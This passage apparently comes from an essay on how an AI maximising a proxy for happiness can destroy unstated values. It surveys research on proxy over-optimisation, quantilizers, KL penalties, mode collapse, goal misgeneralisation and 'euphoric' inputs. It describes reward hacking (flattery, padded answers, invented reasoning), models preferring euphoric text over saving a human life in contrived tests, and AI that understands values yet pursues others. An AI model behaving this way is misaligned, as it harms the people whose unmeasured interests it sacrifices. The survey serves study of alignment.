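- the robot's score rises with every feature the proxy mentions, and the robot keeps going until it gets as close as possible to the highest score.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted feature will be at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the resources to increase a feature in the proxy, and score higher, so the world would not yet have settled. The robot would do this even if it did not dislike the omitted feature, as long as it had another use for the resources.

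Suppose three things made the harbour hour good: relief (*a*), the daughter's company (*b*), and something the woman has never put into words (*c*). They share a budget of three units, so *a* + *b* + *c* = 3, and the value of the hour is

U = ln *a* + ln *b* + ln *c*.

With logarithms, doubling *a*, *b* or *c* adds the same amount of value, and value falls without limit as any of them approaches zero. The robot's proxy is ln *a* + ln *b*, which omits *c* because nobody specified it.

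| | *a* | *b* | *c* | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | −0.29 | −0.29 |
| Robot improves *a* and *b* but leaves *c* alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot maximises the proxy, partway through | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.25 |
| Robot maximises the proxy, nearly finished | 1.495 | 1.495 | 0.01 | 0.80 | −3.80 |

Partway through, the woman is still slightly better off than at the start, even though half of *c* is gone. Somebody who checked the robot's early work would find an improvement and might let it continue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is a website that recommends content. Its designers measure advertising revenue and engagement quality but leave out diversity and community well-being. The total value rises at first, levels off and then falls.

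They acknowledge that losing an omitted feature is not always bad. If the value of the hour were simply *a* + *b* + *c*, the robot could reduce *c* to zero without any overall loss, because each unit would do just as much good elsewhere. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss is certain to grow without limit. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted feature must be able to fall low enough. The logarithmic example meets these conditions, but the sum does not.

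The theorem does not settle the dispute between the copyist and the hedonist. A hedonist thinks enough extra pleasure can make up for the loss of anything else, so she needs to worry about an omitted detail only if pleasure depends on it. But if a detail matters and nothing can replace it, she can't expect it to survive just because the AI has no reason to attack it.

NeurIPS's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) summarises reviewers' doubts about how far the results apply to current systems. One reason for doubt is that real features do not always compete. The woman cannot have the sun's warmth without its light, so a robot that increased the warmth would keep the light too, even if nobody had mentioned the light.

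### Leaving the rest alone

The robot that leaves *c* alone follows a policy close to faithful reproduction. It changes only the parts that somebody understands well enough to improve. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under this restriction, any gain in the proxy is a real gain if the proxy correctly scores the features it includes.

The robot has to avoid disturbing features that nobody has told it about, which is difficult. It could try to change only relief and company, but changing the woman's relief would alter much else in her brain. This policy would also preserve any existing shortage. If *c* had started at 0.1, the robot could have reached a value of at most −1.56 without changing *c*, when 0 was possible.

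Alternatively, people could give the robot a new proxy from time to time. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares this problem to business contracts, which cannot cover every eventuality and which parties sometimes leave incomplete because they expect to renegotiate. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular updates steadily improve the outcome if each new proxy contains the features people care most about then, the robot wastes nothing, and it works slowly enough for people to keep up. If the robot also holds everything outside the current proxy fixed, and people choose the features well, it can eventually reach the best possible state.

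The woman cannot put *c* into a new proxy, because she cannot name it. She might still notice that her hours were getting worse and switch the robot off. If somebody had kept a recording of an earlier hour, they could then restore what was missing without finding out what it was.

### Choosing at random from the best

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an AI that does not fully maximise its proxy. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that her "quantilizer" starts with a reference distribution of actions, such as those people might take, weighted by how likely they are to take them. It ranks the actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*.

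With *q* = 0.1, the quantilizer picks from the top tenth, so no option is more than ten times as likely as it was in the reference distribution. If each option *x* has a hidden cost c(x) that is never negative, then

expected hidden cost ≤ (1/*q*) × expected hidden cost under the reference.

Suppose a library holds recordings of 1,000 happy hours, each from a different person. One of them had taken a drug that raised the measured pleasure signal in his brain to the highest level in the library but left him barely conscious. A builder who copies an hour at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of copying his. If the builder picks at random from the 100 hours with the strongest signal, the chance is 1 in 100. With the top ten it is 1 in 10, and a builder who picks the hour with the strongest signal is certain to copy his.

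Armstrong's naive hedonium is made of copies of the most joyful moment anyone has lived. To find that moment, the builder searches all of human history for the highest score on some measure of joy, and this search is very likely to select a moment that the measure badly overrates. Keeping every detail of the moment seems cautious, but it doesn't help if the builder chose the wrong moment to copy.

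He should also draw from the top ten hours separately for each copy. If he draws one hour and fills the galaxy with it, he has a one in ten chance of making every copy worthless. If he draws separately, about a tenth of the copies will be worthless.

The guarantee assumes that the proxy errs only by overrating things. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out what happens if it can also underrate them. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 hours each contain a hidden good worth 1 unit, and the other 100 each contain a hidden harm of 9 units. These average to zero, so the reference looks harmless. But if the 100 bad hours have the highest scores, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 will choose one of them every time and lose 9 units. This is the worst that can happen if no hour hides more than 1 unit of good and the reference average is zero. Carey proves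 that without a limit on hidden goods or harms, only straightforward imitation of the reference has any guarantee.

This weakness matters for a builder of happy hours because unformulated details could easily be hidden goods. Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of human players. In one, the proxy rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, but the designer wanted it to hop along without falling. In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better than agents that simply maximised the proxy. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, and did slightly worse than imitation in the other two. *When to use quantilization* similarly concludes from the theory that quantilizing helps if some fairly common actions are much better than average, and that otherwise imitation is usually best.

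Taylor showed that quantilizers do badly when they make a series of choices. If a disaster requires three unusual choices in a row, and the quantilizer makes each one ten times as likely as it is in the reference distribution, the disaster becomes 1,000 times as likely.

A quantilizer also never chooses anything outside its reference distribution. If the reference contains only human hours, the quantilizer will never build a stripped mind, however much pleasure such a mind might produce. A hedonist could add stripped designs to the reference, but then the guarantee would depend on the average hidden loss of value from those designs, which nobody knows.

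### Paying to depart from the reference

Developers of language models often use a related method. They train a reward model, a program that predicts how people would rate an answer, and then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. To keep the language model close to a reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training, they lower each predicted rating by a penalty that grows with the difference between the two models' answers.

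Let p₀(x) be the probability of output *x* under the reference, p(x) its probability after training, and r(x) its reward. Developers usually measure the difference between the two distributions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, which is the average of ln(p(x)/p₀(x)) over the new outputs. Training aims to maximise the average reward minus β × KL, where β sets the size of the penalty. The best possible result is

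p(x) proportional to p₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β).

A large β keeps the outputs close to the reference, and a small β comes close to pure optimisation. In both cases, the system cannot produce an output that has zero probability under the reference.

If the drugged man's hour scores 10 and the other hours in the library of 1,000 all score 1, his hour has about a 2 per cent chance of being selected with β = 3, up from 0.1 per cent. With β = 1, the chance is 89 per cent. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would never give his hour more than a 1 per cent chance, however high it scored. The penalty sets no such limit, so a single large enough error in the reward can outweigh it.

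*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives an exact formula for how much average reward this method can gain, and compares the results under a proxy with those under the true reward. The comparison assumes that errors in the proxy average out to zero over the different reward models that developers might have trained. This is reasonable for random errors in people's ratings, but it fails for a detail that no rater can see or describe, because every reward model would have the same error.

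### More optimisation, worse results

In 2023 Leo Gao and colleagues reported how the true reward changes as optimisation of a proxy continues. One method they studied generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) restates their formula for this method, which can be written as

true reward = d₀ + d₁√K − d₂K,

where K is the distance from the reference and grows with the logarithm of *n*. The square root dominates at first, so the true reward rises. Later the last term takes over and it falls.

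If d₀ = 0, d₁ = 1, d₂ = 0.2 and K is taken as ln *n*, a builder choosing an exemplar does best by picking the highest-scoring of about 500 happy hours. If he searches 72 billion, the highest-scoring hour is no better than one picked at random. These numbers are invented for illustration, and nobody has tested whether the formula holds for happy hours.

Newer training methods have not removed the problem. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* notes that it also affects direct preference optimisation, which trains on people's choices without a separate reward model, and that the decline can begin during the first pass through the training data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies how far developers should let a model move from its reference. This depends on how many human comparisons they used to build the proxy, because that number affects when further optimisation starts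 to do harm. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists padded answers, flattery and invented reasoning among the familiar symptoms in language models.

A builder could try dropping the reference and rewarding variety directly. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tested a method of this kind on three sizes of the Pythia language model. A well-tuned reference penalty kept training stable. Without the reference, the middle-sized model (2.8 billion parameters) over-optimised severely, while the smaller and larger models moved about as far from their starting points as it did without collapsing. So a reference gives some protection that a general preference for variety does not, but distance from the reference is an unreliable measure of how much harm training has done.

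### How variety disappears

Even with a reference penalty, preference training can remove variety. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer one of two synonyms, 40 per cent prefer the other, and the reference model uses them equally often. In the standard model of such choices, the two rewards differ by ln(0.6/0.4). With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, the trained model uses the more popular word 98 per cent of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) argues more generally that this kind of training greatly over-represents the majority.

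Rare options stay rare even when they are just as good. If two answers earn the same reward and one is a hundred times as common in the reference, it stays a hundred times as common under the formula. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites a proof by Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues that the usual form of training aims at a distribution with a single peak. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the problem to maximising average reward, which would explain why it persists even when developers tune the penalty carefully.

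The effect shows up in practice. *The One-Word Census* (2026) summarises a study in which researchers put 26,000 open-ended queries to language models. Individual models repeated themselves, and different models' answers resembled each other even more.

Some of the lost variety may not be worth keeping. One study cited in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* found that preference-trained models are more varied if one counts only high-quality answers. Collapse is also not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models trained only to imitate examples can be too varied or too uniform, and that more of the same training brings them closer to the variety in the examples. This suggests that imitation preserves variety better than optimisation does. People's ratings contribute to the loss of variety because raters tend to favour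 conventional answers over less conventional ones that are equally correct, and collecting more ratings does not correct this.

A builder could easily overlook a loss of variety. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that measuring the quality of one output at a time cannot detect this loss, because each output may be excellent on its own. For an AI to keep the variety in a library of happy hours, its target must include how often each kind of hour occurs in the library.

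### Looking for whatever makes a model report happiness

Researchers have now run a small version of the search for maximum happiness on language models. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* reports tests of 56 models by Richard Ren and colleagues. Williams (2026) explains the method in *Do bots feel bad?*. The researchers showed a model two conversation transcripts, laid out as if it had taken part in them, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". They calculated a score for each conversation from many such choices. They also asked models to rate their happiness from 1 to 7.

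The researchers then used reinforcement learning to search for text that would do best in these comparisons, and named such inputs "euphorics". One result, for a model with 72 billion parameters, lists warm sunlight, children's laughter, fresh bread, soft grass, a loved one's hand and a cup of tea. It resembles the woman's list from the harbour wall, without the unformulated details. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #72* mentions models that ranked cosy afternoons above curing cancer, and in some contrived tests models chose a euphoric text over saving a human life.

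*Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* (Gioino, 2026) describes how researchers made euphoric images by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels thousands of times. The finished images still look like noise to people, but the models described them as kittens, baby pandas, or a smiling woman holding a laughing baby. After seeing one, a model reported more happiness, wrote more cheerfully, and was less likely to end the conversation, and its performance on ordinary tests did not suffer. When models could choose repeatedly among several options, they came to pick the one that delivered a euphoric image most of the times they chose.

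Ren takes these results as a sign that the measures reflect one underlying thing, since the search used only the models' choices and the other measures improved as well. This is some evidence, but across 42 models the average correlation between the ratings and the scores from choices was 0.47, which leaves most of the variation in each unexplained by the other. All the measures also rely on what models write or choose, so a model trained to sound like a cheerful assistant could do well on all of them without feeling anything.

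Williams argues that the tests do not distinguish pleasure from other things that could produce the same results. A model that picks one conversation over another might be reporting a preference, judging which was better, or playing a character who would have enjoyed the chosen one more. The philosopher Jeff Sebo made a similar point to Gioino about the assistant character that companies train their models to play.

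Ren and colleagues do not claim to know whether the models feel anything. If the models feel nothing, the researchers have produced a small-scale version of the future that Bostrom feared. If the models do feel something, the noisy images might be a first step towards hedonium, because they would show that joy does not require a scene any human would enjoy. The researchers also reversed the method to make inputs that lower the scores, and they advise against scaling up that work in case the models can suffer.

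### What an AI learns from examples

Instead of devising a score, a designer could show an AI thousands of happy hours and train it to make more of the same. The AI would learn whatever features it uses to tell the examples apart from other things, so it would be abstracting from them rather than copying them. Nobody would have read the description it formed, and it could settle on the wrong features, as a listener can misunderstand what someone is pointing at.

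In a well-known example published in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a simple video game in which it had to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It had played perfectly in training because "reach the coin" and "go right" had always led to the same place.

An AI trained on examples of happy hours might learn that sunshine is part of happiness. The designer could correct this by adding happy hours at night and miserable ones on a sunny beach. But she can separate two features only if some examples have one without the other. Every happy hour on record took place in a living brain, nearly always one with memory, senses and much else besides pleasure. No number of these examples could teach an AI whether pleasure would survive without all of that. Its safest option would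 be to keep the whole brain.

### Copying the judge

In 2012 the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested using a faithful copy of a person to define an AI's goal. Researchers would record a great deal of data about one person's brain and use it to define an emulation of her mathematically. They would then define a situation in which the emulated person has a powerful computer and as much time as she likes to think about what is good, before writing down a function that scores possible worlds. The AI's goal would be to maximise whatever function she would write.

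The AI can estimate what she would conclude without running the full emulation, much as an engineer can estimate the result of a calculation too long to carry out. It can revise the estimate as it learns more.

The woman could specify that an emulation of herself should judge each case, which avoids some of the problems with copying a happy hour. The emulation doesn't have to feel anything as long as it reaches the conclusions she would have reached, so it can be a less exact copy than a hedonist would need of a mind meant to enjoy itself. It also uses hardly any of the galaxy's energy, because the AI needs only one judge. And the emulation keeps her ability to recognise a good hour, even if she can't explain how she does it. She therefore doesn't need to write a rule for which hours are good, which would be impossible if McDowell is right that no rule captures them.

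But the result depends heavily on how the judge deliberates. Someone who spends the equivalent of centuries alone with a computer may come to value things that she and everyone she knew would have found appalling. Dai and his reader expected that thinking alone would lead them to very different values, so the choice of judge could determine what happens to the galaxy. Like the woman herself, the judge could not try out a stripped mind and then come back to compare, but she would have far more time to work on a theory of pleasure than any neuroscientist has had.

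### Knowing what people value and acting on it

Language models have made some people more optimistic about Bostrom's programmer. In 2023 the writer Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people can, which earlier writers on AI risk seemed to think would be very hard. If so, the programmer could use a model's judgement in place of a definition. Yudkowsky and others replied that they had always expected a very intelligent AI to understand human values, and that they worried it would pursue something else anyway.

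A con man may know exactly what his victim cares about without caring about it himself. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) looked for a similar gap in language models. The researchers had each model rank a set of outcomes, then attached either a high-ranked or a low-ranked outcome to a task and asked blind judges to compare the results. The judges preferred the work done for high-ranked outcomes 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear improvement.

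So a model's ranking of outcomes is a poor guide to how well it will work to bring them about. But the models may already have been doing their best, in which case an incentive couldn't have improved their work. And the models in Ren's experiments did act on their stated preferences when they had a straightforward choice.

Suppose developers solved the problem of motivation and trained an AI that sincerely pursued happiness as a language model understands it. That understanding comes largely from what people have written, and people write down much less than they experience. The model may have picked up patterns that no writer stated, just as the woman can read her daughter's face without knowing how, so it could well judge a harbour hour better than her own list would. But people have written almost nothing from experience about minds without memory or language. If an AI searched trillions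 of stripped designs for the one its model of happiness rated highest, it would be relying on that model to judge minds it had almost no way to learn about.
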